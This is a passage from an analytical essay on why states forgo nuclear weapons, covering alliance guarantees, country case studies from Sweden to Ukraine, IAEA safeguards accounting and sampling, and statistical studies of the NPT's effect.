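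Dalton thinks this underestimates the danger to the United States. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, it would still expect American help, and China would still plan to strike American forces nearby. A nuclear-armed ally might also take more risks. Prosecutors accuse Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in 2024 to provoke a response that would justify martial law, and Dalton argues such a provocation would have been more dangerous if South Korea had had nuclear weapons.

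The case for friendly proliferation is weakest for the years before an ally's arsenal is ready. Dalton estimates that an ally might need 100 or more weapons before its enemies gave up hope of stopping it. Until then it could face sabotage, sanctions or attack. Many of Chevreuil's interviewees thought it would need American protection for at least a decade, which could cost the United States more than keeping its present forces abroad. Reliable protection for that long would reduce the ally's need for a bomb, and without it the ally might not survive until its arsenal was ready.

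Nuclear weapons also tend to outlast friendships between states. The United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it needed help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The programme later became a source of technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya.

The spread of nuclear weapons would also be hard to limit to one or two allies. A German bomb might lead Poland to want one, and a Japanese bomb would probably push South Korea to follow. Russia and China might then arm friends of their own. Supporters answer that the NPT survived earlier exceptions, such as American acceptance of India's arsenal. But India never joined the treaty, while Germany or Japan would have to break it or leave, and American help would violate Article I. Quietly tolerating an ally's programme is harder to call a violation, but other members would still conclude that the rules depended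 on who their friends were.

The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from alliances. Dalton's warning about being dragged into an ally's war applies only if the United States stays in the alliance. Some supporters of friendly proliferation want it to leave, and think it could if its allies had their own nuclear weapons. The allies would then lose American protection just as they became targets. For a country as exposed as South Korea or Poland, building nuclear weapons on those terms seems unwise unless American protection has already gone.

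### Why the lack of a new allied bomb settles little

No American ally is known to have decided to build nuclear weapons. Several capable allies have seriously doubted American protection but responded in other ways. This counts against the simplest version of the alliance explanation, in which any serious doubt about a protector soon leads to a weapons programme.

It doesn't refute the more careful version, because protection has weakened without disappearing. The defence treaties remain in force, and the Trump administration still says its nuclear guarantee to NATO will last. *False Alarm?* (Lanoszka 2019), written during Trump's first term, argued that rhetoric alone would not push allies towards a bomb, since Nixon's talk of burden-sharing had not worried South Korea's president until the troop cuts came. If Lanoszka is right, only a large troop withdrawal would really test the more careful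 version.

Allies have also had little time to act. Macron made his offer nine months ago, and Dalton suggests that allies may wait for the 2028 American election before deciding whether the change is permanent. A government that had decided to build a bomb would try to hide the programme, so it might not come to light for years.

Other barriers could also be holding allies back. SWP says that preparing for a bomb would do enormous political damage and does not yet seem necessary to European governments. The threat of abandonment may now be a weaker barrier. Dalton thinks allies have probably already taken the risk of an American exit into account, which would weaken Washington's leverage. If allies still hold back, inspections, sanctions or norms may explain more of their restraint.

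Supporters of the alliance explanation need to say what would count against it, or they could always claim that protection had not weakened enough. A fair test would be a large American troop withdrawal from an exposed ally that can build a bomb and has found no other protector. If that ally did no weapons-related work over the next ten years, such as designing a warhead or hiding nuclear material from inspectors, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. An ally that joined France's initiative or bought more missiles would be a less useful case, because it would have replaced some of the protection it lost.

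## Why states without a protector have also complied

About 149 of the treaty's 186 non-nuclear parties have no nuclear umbrella, yet nearly all of them have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Alliances therefore can't fully explain the NPT's record, although most of these countries had little reason to want a bomb.

### Which countries are a real test

Many governments gave up very little by joining the NPT. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) reports a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar of when countries joined between 1968 and 2000. Countries joined fairly quickly if their surroundings were peaceful or if they would have found a bomb technically or economically difficult to build, while those with more to lose by renouncing one took longer.

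An unprotected country tests the alliance explanation only if it had a dangerous enemy and the means to build a bomb, but didn't build one. There can't be many such countries, because many that could build a bomb are American allies, and some of the others, such as Brazil, face no serious threat.

In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen names Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan among the many insecure countries that had neither a security guarantee nor nuclear weapons. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because none of the five had much of a nuclear industry and Vietnam had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union from 1978. Debs and Monteiro would expect most weak, unprotected countries to forgo nuclear weapons anyway.

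The next table sorts the countries that scholars discuss most.

| Country | Serious threat? | Means to build a bomb? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1950s and 1960s | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes | No treaty, but hopes of American help |
| Egypt, from the 1960s | Yes, Israel | Very limited | No guarantee |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1970s and 1980s | Little | Yes | An American treaty of doubtful value |
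| South Africa, 1970s and 1980s | Yes, until about 1989 | Yes; it built six weapons | None |
| Ukraine, since 2014 | Yes, Russia | Some | Assurances, and later Western arms |

Sweden and Ukraine come closest to a real test, and even they had some outside help.

### Sweden

Sweden's armed forces asked for a report on nuclear weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how Sweden designed a civilian reactor programme that could also supply plutonium for weapons. By 1955 defence researchers thought a bomb was feasible and planned for 100 tactical weapons. When Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, it still lacked a plant to extract plutonium and a secure supply of the heavy water its reactors needed.

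The Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, favoured a bomb at first. His Social Democratic party was split, and its women's federation campaigned against it, so he kept postponing the decision. Researchers continued to study weapons design under the name "protection research". The delay gave opponents time to organise. Public support for a bomb fell from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 per cent. The armed forces lost enthusiasm too. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried about paying for its new fighter.

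Sweden was formally neutral, but Bergenäs notes that some analysts suggest it made a deal for American nuclear protection. In 1960 President Eisenhower did adopt a policy, the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*, under which the United States would be ready to help Sweden, through NATO or the UN, if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Under the same policy, officials were to discourage Sweden from acquiring a nuclear bomb. But Jonter finds no evidence that the United States ever told the Swedish government that it intended to help.

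Sweden's Commission on Neutrality Policy, a government inquiry, later searched the archives for secret ties to the West. Its report, *Had There Been a War* (1994), reports no war plans that prepared for joint operations. It did find that Sweden had assigned about thirty officers to liaison work in case of war and had a secure telex link to the American air force in West Germany. The Americans had a reason to keep things vague, because they had decided in 1952 not to let Sweden think it could enjoy all the benefits of NATO without the obligations.

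Swedish officials nonetheless came to believe that Sweden had American protection. A defence committee appointed in 1965 concluded that the country was in effect under the nuclear umbrella, much like its neighbours, because any attacker had to consider that another power might respond with nuclear weapons. RAND's *Sweden Without the Bomb* calls this "a most astonishing logic". It seems less astonishing given Sweden's location, since a Soviet army there would have endangered Norway and Denmark, which were both in NATO.

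Still, the order of events limits how much this belief can explain. Erlander had doubts about the bomb by 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that it would make Sweden more vulnerable. According to the National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?*, he had privately decided against the bomb by the mid-1960s. Jonter thinks the supposed umbrella mattered more to the armed forces and the Conservatives, who found it easier to drop the plan once they believed Sweden was protected.

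The United States had never promised to protect Sweden, so it could not threaten to withdraw its protection. Its leverage came from the missiles Sweden wanted to buy and from cheap reactor fuel, which buyers had to agree not to use for weapons.

### Egypt

Egypt never built nuclear weapons, though it fought Israel in 1967 and 1973, when Israel probably had them. President Gamal Abdel Nasser said in 1960 that Egypt would get a bomb if Israel did, but he signed the NPT in 1968, and Egypt put off ratifying it until 1981. Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, which lasted from 1971 to 1976, did not oblige the Soviet Union to fight.

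Egypt's restraint is only limited evidence that a threatened country can do without both a protector and a bomb. Egypt may have had other reasons for holding back, but its weakness would have been enough. It had only a small research reactor and would have needed years of foreign help. Israel was also likely to attack a serious programme, as it showed by bombing an Iraqi reactor a few months after Egypt ratified the treaty.

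### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had the opposite combination, with capable nuclear industries but no pressing need for a bomb. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen 1994) traces both countries' nuclear programmes to nationalist governments in the early 1950s. Brazil's research chief tried to buy uranium enrichment equipment from West Germany as early as 1954. Later governments in both countries rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and sections of the Brazilian armed forces ran a secret "parallel program" with weapons applications.

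Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate on nuclear matters in 1980, when both were under military rule. In November 1990 Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor renounced nuclear weapons and agreed that each country would inspect the other. Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995, and Brazil until 1998, so the treaty explains little of their earlier restraint.

Both also belonged to a collective defence treaty with the United States, but the treaty did not help Argentina in 1982, when Washington backed Britain in the Falklands War. Argentina lost that war to a nuclear-armed country and still did not build a bomb. But Britain wanted only the islands, so the defeat did not threaten Argentina's survival.

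### South Africa

South Africa had no protector, faced Cuban troops in Angola, and had the strongest army in its region. It built a small nuclear arsenal, as Debs and Monteiro would predict. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991.

The timing fits the security explanation, because South Africa disarmed once the danger had passed. But de Klerk's government was also trying to end the country's isolation and the sanctions against it, and it may not have wanted to leave a nuclear arsenal to a government led by the African National Congress. Solingen counts South Africa as a case of a government opening up to the world economy. These changes all came within about two years, so historians can't tell from their order which mattered most.

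### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine. Potter finds that Ukraine's leaders thought the main dangers were economic collapse and separatism in Crimea, and nuclear weapons would have helped with neither. They also knew that they would lose foreign money and technology if they kept the weapons. Ukraine agreed to give them up and joined the NPT on 5 December 1994, the day it signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain.

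The three powers pledged to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them alongside a nuclear-armed ally. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three powers would ask the UN Security Council to help, and they would consult if questions arose about any of these promises.

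None of this obliged anyone to fight for Ukraine, so the Americans chose the English word "assurances" instead of "guarantees". However, the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that also means "guarantees". The promise to go to the Security Council was weaker still, because it covered only nuclear attacks and threats, and Russia has a veto there. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations and Russia refused to take part.

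Ukraine did not have a working nuclear arsenal to keep. To get one, it would have had to take control of the warheads from Moscow and maintain them without Russian factories, while its economy was collapsing and both Russia and the West opposed it. Many people have since concluded that Ukraine should have kept the weapons, and SWP reports that some observers now call its decision naive. They may be right that a working arsenal would have deterred Russia.

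Another common conclusion is that only a real security guarantee is worth having. Russia has invaded Ukraine and Georgia but no member of NATO, which fits the alliance explanation, though it may have wanted Ukraine more than it wanted a NATO member such as Estonia. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky treated nuclear weapons and alliance membership as substitutes, saying that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or a place in an alliance like NATO, and that it was choosing NATO.

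NATO has not admitted Ukraine, yet there is no public evidence that Ukraine has started a weapons programme. It has a large nuclear power industry but no plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and Russia would try to destroy any it built. Ukraine also depends on Western arms and money, which it might lose if it broke the NPT. A country can evidently be vulnerable to something like alliance coercion even when no ally is obliged to defend it.

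### Governments that need foreign trade

Solingen links a government's nuclear choices to how it stays in power. Governments that rely on exporters, banks and foreign investors risk sanctions and lost credit if they pursue a weapons programme, which would also direct money to the state enterprises and military budgets they are trying to cut. Those that rely on protected industries, state firms and nationalism have less foreign business to lose and can use a nuclear programme to rally support. Solingen presents this as a tendency that does not hold in every case.

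Argentina and Brazil are her best evidence among unprotected countries. Both took the decisive step in 1990 under presidents who were opening their economies, and Menem's planning director wanted to privatise the Argentine nuclear programme. The absence of a threat explains why neither country needed a bomb, but neither had faced one for decades, so it can't explain why they changed course in 1990. Potter thinks Ukraine fits the theory too.

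The theory is less able to explain Belarus, which also gave up Soviet warheads. According to Potter, its leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons immoral and unnecessary, and trade had little to do with it. Egypt also fits the theory poorly. The publisher's summary of Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* calls it the anomaly of the Middle East, and she dates its change of course to 1971, about three years before President Anwar Sadat opened the economy to foreign investors. Sweden depended on trade while it worked towards a bomb, but most of that work predates the NPT, and her book covers the period since.

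Scholars who stress security reply that a country must be safe before it can concentrate on trade, and that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan grew rich under American protection. Solingen answers that their leaders chose that protection partly because it suited their economic plans. She adds that Japan made its critical nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when its alliance with the United States was at its lowest point. Her reply is fair for Japan, but South Korea and Taiwan are harder for her to explain, because both started weapons programmes while their export economies were booming.

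### Norms and status

Maria Rost Rublee, who studied Egypt and Japan, argues that the NPT changed how governments valued nuclear weapons. They had once seen the weapons as a sign of great-power status, but under the treaty a country gained good standing by giving them up. According to Potter's summary of her work, commitments to the treaty also became harder to abandon, because they created budgets, and officials who had an interest in keeping the commitments.

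Swedish opinion is good evidence that attitudes can change. Support for a bomb more than halved in eight years, while Sweden became a leading advocate of disarmament. The change has lasted. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, finds no political or public support for a Swedish bomb today, although some politicians have raised the question and 41 per cent of Swedes would accept American nuclear weapons in Sweden.

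But Swedes had other reasons to change their minds in the 1960s. The Commission on Neutrality Policy notes that war in Europe seemed less likely after the Cuban missile crisis and that Sweden's conventional forces improved. Security-minded scholars can therefore argue that the norm spread because the danger had declined.

Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt find that the share of the world's states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960, and they partly credit a 1961 UN resolution, proposed by Ireland, that called for a non-proliferation treaty. But the share is a poor measure because decolonisation was creating dozens of new states, few of which could have built a bomb. If the same ten countries had worked on nuclear weapons from 1960 to 1970, their share of UN members would still have fallen from 10 to 8 per cent.

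Iraq and Libya fit the theory worst, because both joined the treaty and pursued a bomb anyway. They faced the same norm as everyone else, so something else must explain why they ignored it. Potter reports that thirteen country studies found little evidence that norms alone explain much of the difference between countries. Several did find that the treaty strengthened officials who already opposed a bomb.

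### Leaders and national identity

Jacques Hymans thinks the NPT looks successful mainly because few leaders have ever wanted a bomb. In his view, those who have are "oppositional nationalists", who intensely fear a foreign enemy and are sure that their own nation is at least its equal. They want the weapon because they are afraid, and are proud enough to believe they can build it and handle the consequences.

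Argentina's military rulers were proud of their nuclear industry, but Hymans argues that they saw Brazil more as a rival than a mortal enemy, so they wanted nuclear technology without the bomb. A theory based only on threats would have trouble explaining why they spent so much on that technology.

Nasser is a problem for Hymans's theory because he led the Arab cause against Israel and had plenty of fear and pride, yet signed the NPT. A scholar who emphasises security would answer that Egypt was too weak to build a bomb whatever its president felt, and that leaders with dangerous neighbours are often afraid for good reason. Hymans tries to separate a leader's outlook from the country's situation by analysing speeches, but leaders also use speeches to frighten enemies and win votes.

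### Promises between neighbours

A country may want a bomb mainly because its neighbour might get one. If both can show that they are abstaining, neither needs one. In the earlier example, the drawbacks of building a bomb add up to 50 for an unprotected state, so it would abstain if a neighbour's promise cut the bomb's value from 100 to below 50.

Nuclear-weapon-free zones apply this idea to whole regions. Their members promise not to make, acquire, test or possess nuclear weapons. Robichaud, in Asterisk, argues that joining a zone as well as the NPT lets countries send their neighbours a credible signal and avoid a costly arms race. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco created the first zone in a populated region, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed it. Other zones cover the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Through the zone treaties,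 members also seek another security assurance, a promise from the five nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons against them. Those states have not accepted all of these requests.

Argentina and Brazil are again the best case, but it was their mutual inspections that mattered. Both kept the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone from taking effect on their territory for more than twenty years and accepted it only after they had begun inspecting each other. This supports the usual objection that countries join zones once they have stopped fearing their neighbours. South Africa likewise disarmed before Africa had a zone to join.

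The Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone, though one might do the most good there. Iran and Egypt proposed one in 1974, and by 1980 Israel was voting for the idea at the UN. But Israel wants peace with its neighbours first, while Egypt has wanted any settlement to deal with Israel's weapons.

Egypt also shows that a state's restraint does not always depend on its neighbour's, since Egypt joined the NPT while Israel stayed outside with a bomb. The thirteen country studies that Potter describes found little sign that one country's bomb would by itself push others to build their own, even if Iran left the treaty. The studies predicted little proliferation over the following ten years, and no new country acquired nuclear weapons in that time.

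## Whether the treaty and its inspections change what states do

Argentina and Brazil could stop worrying about each other's nuclear programmes once each could inspect the other's. Most NPT members leave inspection to the IAEA. Its inspectors cannot stop a government from taking nuclear material for a bomb, but they can make it likely that others will find out. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official aim of safeguards, which includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection".

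In the inequality from earlier sections, inspections raise d, the chance of detection. If d goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected cost of a programme goes from 50 to 74. An ally has to supply only 26 per cent of a bomb's value to make the state abstain, instead of 50 per cent. A state with no ally would still build, because the bomb is worth 100 to it, which is more than 74. How much inspections matter therefore depends partly on how high they can push d.

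### Counting the material

Safeguards start with the state's own books. Each non-nuclear-weapon state declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. The operators divide each plant into accounting areas, record what enters and leaves, and periodically measure what is there. The gap between the books and the measurements is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

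This gap is hardly ever zero, because no measurement is perfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is too large for measurement error to explain, and typically raise an alarm when it reaches two or three standard deviations of that error.

Checking accounts for missing plutonium works much better in a small plant than in a large one. Suppose a plant extracts 5,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the error in its accounts has a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, or 25 kg. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only when at least 75 kg seemed to be missing. A government could take enough for a bomb without falsifying its accounts, and the loss would look like ordinary error.

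The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The table gives the main quantities, with the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

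| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. An inspector who visits once a month might not discover that plutonium metal was missing until after it had become part of a bomb.

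### How many items to check

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose items at random. If a store held 100 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a government that wanted 8 kg would have to empty eight cans and fill them with something that looked similar.

If inspectors check n of the N cans, each dummy has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d dummies escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the risk of a miss that the agency will accept, and solving for n gives

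n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The same rule appears in the glossary and in a statistical manual, IAEA (1982). With N = 100, d = 8 and β = 0.1, it gives 25.01, so checking about a quarter of the cans gives inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. The agency always rounds up, so the official sample is 26 cans. The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the sample needed. An exact calculation shows that 25 cans are enough, with a 9.1 per cent chance of missing all eight dummies.

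The agency accepts more risk with less dangerous material. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from the Los Alamos laboratory, gives a target of a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but 50 per cent for low-enriched uranium. In its example, a power station has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A government would need 15 of them for a significant quantity, and inspectors would have to check only five to meet the 50 per cent target.

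The number of cans inspectors must open depends partly on how much plutonium each one holds. If each can held 8 kg, one dummy would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to open 90 of the 100 cans to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. A government could also take a little from many cans. If it took a fifth of the plutonium from each of 40 one-kilogram cans, inspectors would have to check only six, but they would need instruments that could tell 0.8 kg from 1 kg, because a simple test for the presence of plutonium would miss the removal.

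Spreading the theft over several stores doesn't help the government. If it takes 4 kg from each of two stores and inspectors sample both by the rule, they have a 32 per cent chance of missing the theft at each store, but only a 10 per cent chance of missing it at both. The manual also treats the problem as a game, in which the government picks the best places to steal from and the inspectors pick the best places to look, and gets nearly the same sample sizes. The formula isn't specific to plutonium, so it could also apply to chips in a data centre.

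Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras. These let inspectors confirm that nobody has opened a store since they last measured it, which is much quicker than measuring it again. Inspectors may also visit several plants at once, or arrive at short notice on a random date, to stop a government from moving the same material from plant to plant ahead of them. At some enrichment plants they have a right to enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that the operator isn't enriching uranium beyond the declared level.

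All of these methods check material that the state has declared, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to a plant that inspectors don't know about.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq showed how much that gap mattered. IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel and found it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, the site where the IAEA had been checking the fuel.

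Danny Bressler, in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, calls Iraq the clearest failure of safeguards. Bressler reports that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and that experts later thought it might have been less than a year from a first test. The Gulf War, which was fought over Kuwait, stopped the program.

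The uranium in that figure was mainly imported reactor fuel already under safeguards, and Iraq's secret plants had produced almost none of it. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to seize this fuel to build a bomb quickly. The accounting had worked in a narrow sense, since the declared fuel was still there. But inspectors who came every few months could not have prevented a sudden seizure, and nobody was looking for the secret plants.

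The rules gave inspectors little chance of finding undeclared sites. On routine visits, they could go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The agency had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed some reason to suspect a place, and it had few sources of information besides the state itself.

### The Additional Protocol and the record since

Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency should check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. States also had to report a new plant when they decided to build it. Previously, they could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived.

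Other reforms needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to provide it. A state that accepts the protocol must declare more, including exports of specialised equipment and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. It must also let inspectors into places beyond its declared plants, often with a day's notice or less. Inspectors can take swabs there, which may reveal traces of enrichment or plutonium work.

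The protocol has brought some secret nuclear work to light. South Korea disclosed its secret experiments in 2004 while preparing its first declarations under the protocol. But joining is voluntary. According to the IAEA, the protocol was in force in 136 states by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. It was not in force in Syria when Syria built its secret reactor, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

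Each year, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in a state with the protocol remains in peaceful use if it finds no sign of missing material, misuse of declared plants or secret activity. It calls this the broader conclusion. For a state without the protocol, it can conclude this only about the material the state has declared.

A clean report can therefore mean very little. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* relays the agency's conclusion that the facilities and material it safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use, but all three countries keep their nuclear arsenals outside those safeguards.

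The next table shows how six of the seven programmes inside the treaty became known. It leaves out Yugoslavia, whose programme attracted little attention while it lasted.

| Programme | What exposed it first | What IAEA inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Defeat in the 1991 war | Missed the secret plants, then oversaw their destruction |
| Syria | Israeli intelligence | Largely missed the reactor |
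| Iran | An opposition group, in 2002 | Described the programme in detail from 2003 |
| Libya | American and British intelligence | Checked the dismantling after 2003 |
| South Korea | American intelligence, in the 1970s | No known part at the time |
| North Korea | American satellites | Found in 1992 that it had understated its plutonium |

Routine inspections didn't find the hidden facilities first in any of these cases. Inspectors were much better at working out what a suspect had done once someone told them where to look. In North Korea, they found that samples didn't match the official account. In Iran, their reports turned an accusation by exiles into evidence that other governments could use. Bressler adds that the IAEA's reputation for independence helped, because few governments believed North Korea when it called the agency an American tool.

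Still, counting who found out first understates the effect of inspections. A government that can't safely use its declared plants has to build secret ones, which costs more, takes longer and gives foreign intelligence agencies something to find. So inspections also raise C, the cost of a programme, even when they don't detect it. This burden seems real, since North Korea left the treaty and expelled the inspectors nearly four years before its first test.

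Inspections also depend on access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify its stock of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is nearly ten significant quantities.

### Does the treaty only attract the willing?

The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that the NPT is an effect of non-proliferation, not a cause. On this view, the selection effect explains the whole record, because the states that joined and complied would have gone without nuclear weapons anyway. Hymans and Solingen are also sceptical that the treaty changes what states do. Pessimists add that the treaty has no means of enforcement, so it could not hold back a government that believed its survival was at stake.

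In *To Go Nuclear or Not* (The National Interest, 2014), Christine Leah and Andreas Lutsch apply the argument to two American allies, West Germany and Australia, and find that the treaty had no effect on their nuclear choices. In their account, West Germany would have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty, because building a bomb risked losing NATO's protection and provoking a Soviet attack. It objected to the NPT as an instrument of the nuclear powers but agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous.

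Leah and Lutsch think Australia could ratify the treaty in 1973 because Asia had become more stable and Australian leaders did not expect to face a major threat without American involvement. They call the American guarantee to Australia "pitifully weak" and note that McNamara thought an Australian bomb would be a sensible option. This is in some tension with their other observation that Australia chose to "outsource" deterrence to the United States because it was cheaper.

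Their evidence is good on what these governments wanted when they joined, but weaker on what effect membership had afterwards. West Germany's signature also mattered to other countries, since Poland and the Soviet Union feared a German bomb. The treaty could therefore have changed what Poland did even if it changed nothing in West Germany.

Those who think the treaty works usually argue first that inspections make cheating riskier and give governments more information about what others are doing. Another argument is that a treaty creates supporters at home. Operators of nuclear power stations, for example, depend on foreign fuel and equipment, and might press their government not to endanger that supply. This seems plausible in a democracy with a large nuclear industry, but such pressure is less likely to have restrained Saddam Hussein.

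### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) counted thirteen statistical studies of NPT membership and proliferation. Six linked membership with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link. The paper also tried to address the objection that only states already willing to forgo nuclear weapons join the treaty.

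They used country-year data for 1970 to 2000 and estimated from each country's characteristics how likely it was to ratify the NPT. They then matched similar country-years, one from a country that had joined the treaty and one from a country that had not. If two countries have similar rivals, incomes and estimated interest in the treaty, and only the one outside it seeks a bomb, the difference is more likely to come from the treaty than if the countries were as different as Pakistan and Luxembourg.

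CSIS reports that the estimated yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for countries outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent for members. Membership seems to cut the chance to about a sixth.

If these were yearly chances of starting a programme, they would add up quickly:

Outside the treaty: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)^30 = 87 per cent over thirty years

Inside the treaty: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^30 = 29 per cent over thirty years

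But applying 29 per cent to all 186 non-nuclear parties would imply about 54 weapons programmes inside the treaty. Baker lists seven.

Part of the explanation is that the estimates cover only some members. Matching uses only the countries and years for which the data contain a reasonably similar country with the opposite treaty status. Many small, safe countries joined early and had no interest in a bomb, so researchers can learn little from them about what a tempted country would do. The estimates are best read as describing countries that could plausibly have joined or stayed out, at a time when some similar countries were still outside the treaty. An average over all members would be much lower.

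Another part may be the way the study counts programmes. If a country scores 1 in every year that it pursues a bomb, a ten-year programme counts ten times. With one row of data per country per year, seven ten-year programmes would fill 70 rows. Over thirty years, 186 parties would produce 5,580 rows, so about 1.3 per cent would show pursuit, which is close to 1.14 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, since the study ends in 2000 and many countries joined late. But the calculation shows why a yearly rate of pursuit need not be a yearly chance of starting, and why the 29 per cent is not a forecast for a typical member.

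The comparison between members and non-members is more useful than either number alone, though it depends on how well the matching worked. Governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

As a made-up example, suppose the treaty has no effect, and countries determined to get a bomb have a 10 per cent chance of pursuing one in any year, while the rest have a 0.5 per cent chance. To produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's two figures, about 65 per cent of the matched non-members would have to be determined to get a bomb, compared with 7 per cent of the matched members.

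That is a big gap to remain after careful matching, but it isn't absurd, because the countries that stayed outside the treaty longest included India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all built a bomb. The study is good evidence that the treaty reduces proliferation among countries that might want a bomb, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

### Why the effect may be impossible to identify

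In the second part of the CSIS series, Bressler argues that better data might not settle whether the NPT changes what states do. The ideal experiment would be to rerun history without the treaty and see which countries built a bomb. The next best would be to assign membership by lottery, so that members and non-members had the same nuclear ambitions on average. Neither is possible, because history can't be rerun and governments choose whether to join.

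Bressler imagines three kinds of member. The first never wanted a bomb, so the treaty doesn't change what it does. The second wanted one but joined reluctantly, because of pressure from allies, the promise of nuclear technology or the fear of becoming an outcast, and then finds that inspections and the threat of punishment make a bomb too risky. The third joined under a government with no nuclear ambitions, and a later government regrets joining but can't leave without revealing its plans. Iran resembles the third kind, since the Shah's government ratified the treaty and the Islamic Republic inherited the commitment.

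The treaty restrains reluctant and regretful members but not uninterested ones, and researchers can't tell from the data which members are which. A government that wants a bomb has every reason to act like one that doesn't, and even an uninterested government may fall under suspicion. Economists call a question like this fundamentally unidentified, because the supposed cause is so mixed with other causes that no available comparison can isolate its effect.

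One solution would be to find something that pushed countries into the treaty without otherwise affecting their interest in a bomb, which statisticians call an instrumental variable. A supplier's condition, like the one Canada set for South Korea's reactor, doesn't qualify, because countries that want reactors may differ from others in their nuclear ambitions, and a reactor also makes a bomb easier to build.

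Bressler is right that no single number for the treaty's effect deserves much confidence. But historians can still find out whether officials feared inspectors, moved work to secret sites, or delayed a decision because the treaty made the consequences worse. Bressler, too, concludes that the treaty has probably made proliferation harder to carry out and easier to stop. The evidence for that conclusion is better than the evidence for any estimate of how many bombs the treaty prevented.

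### Trusting that others will comply

Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues that a government deciding whether to keep its promise has to guess whether the treaty will hold, and that its best evidence is how other members have behaved so far. Members become more likely to comply as years pass with few violations, but widespread cheating would make them more likely to cheat too. Kaplow finds this reasoning in Japan's past debates about a bomb, and statistical tests on weapons programmes by NPT members support it.

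If that is correct, the treaty's success partly sustains itself. Kaplow notes that most people expected little of the NPT when it entered into force and that analysts still predict its collapse. But a government deciding today has more than fifty years of evidence that nearly everyone complies, which no government had in 1970. One conspicuous violation might therefore do more damage than the loss of one member, because it could make other governments doubt that the rest will comply.

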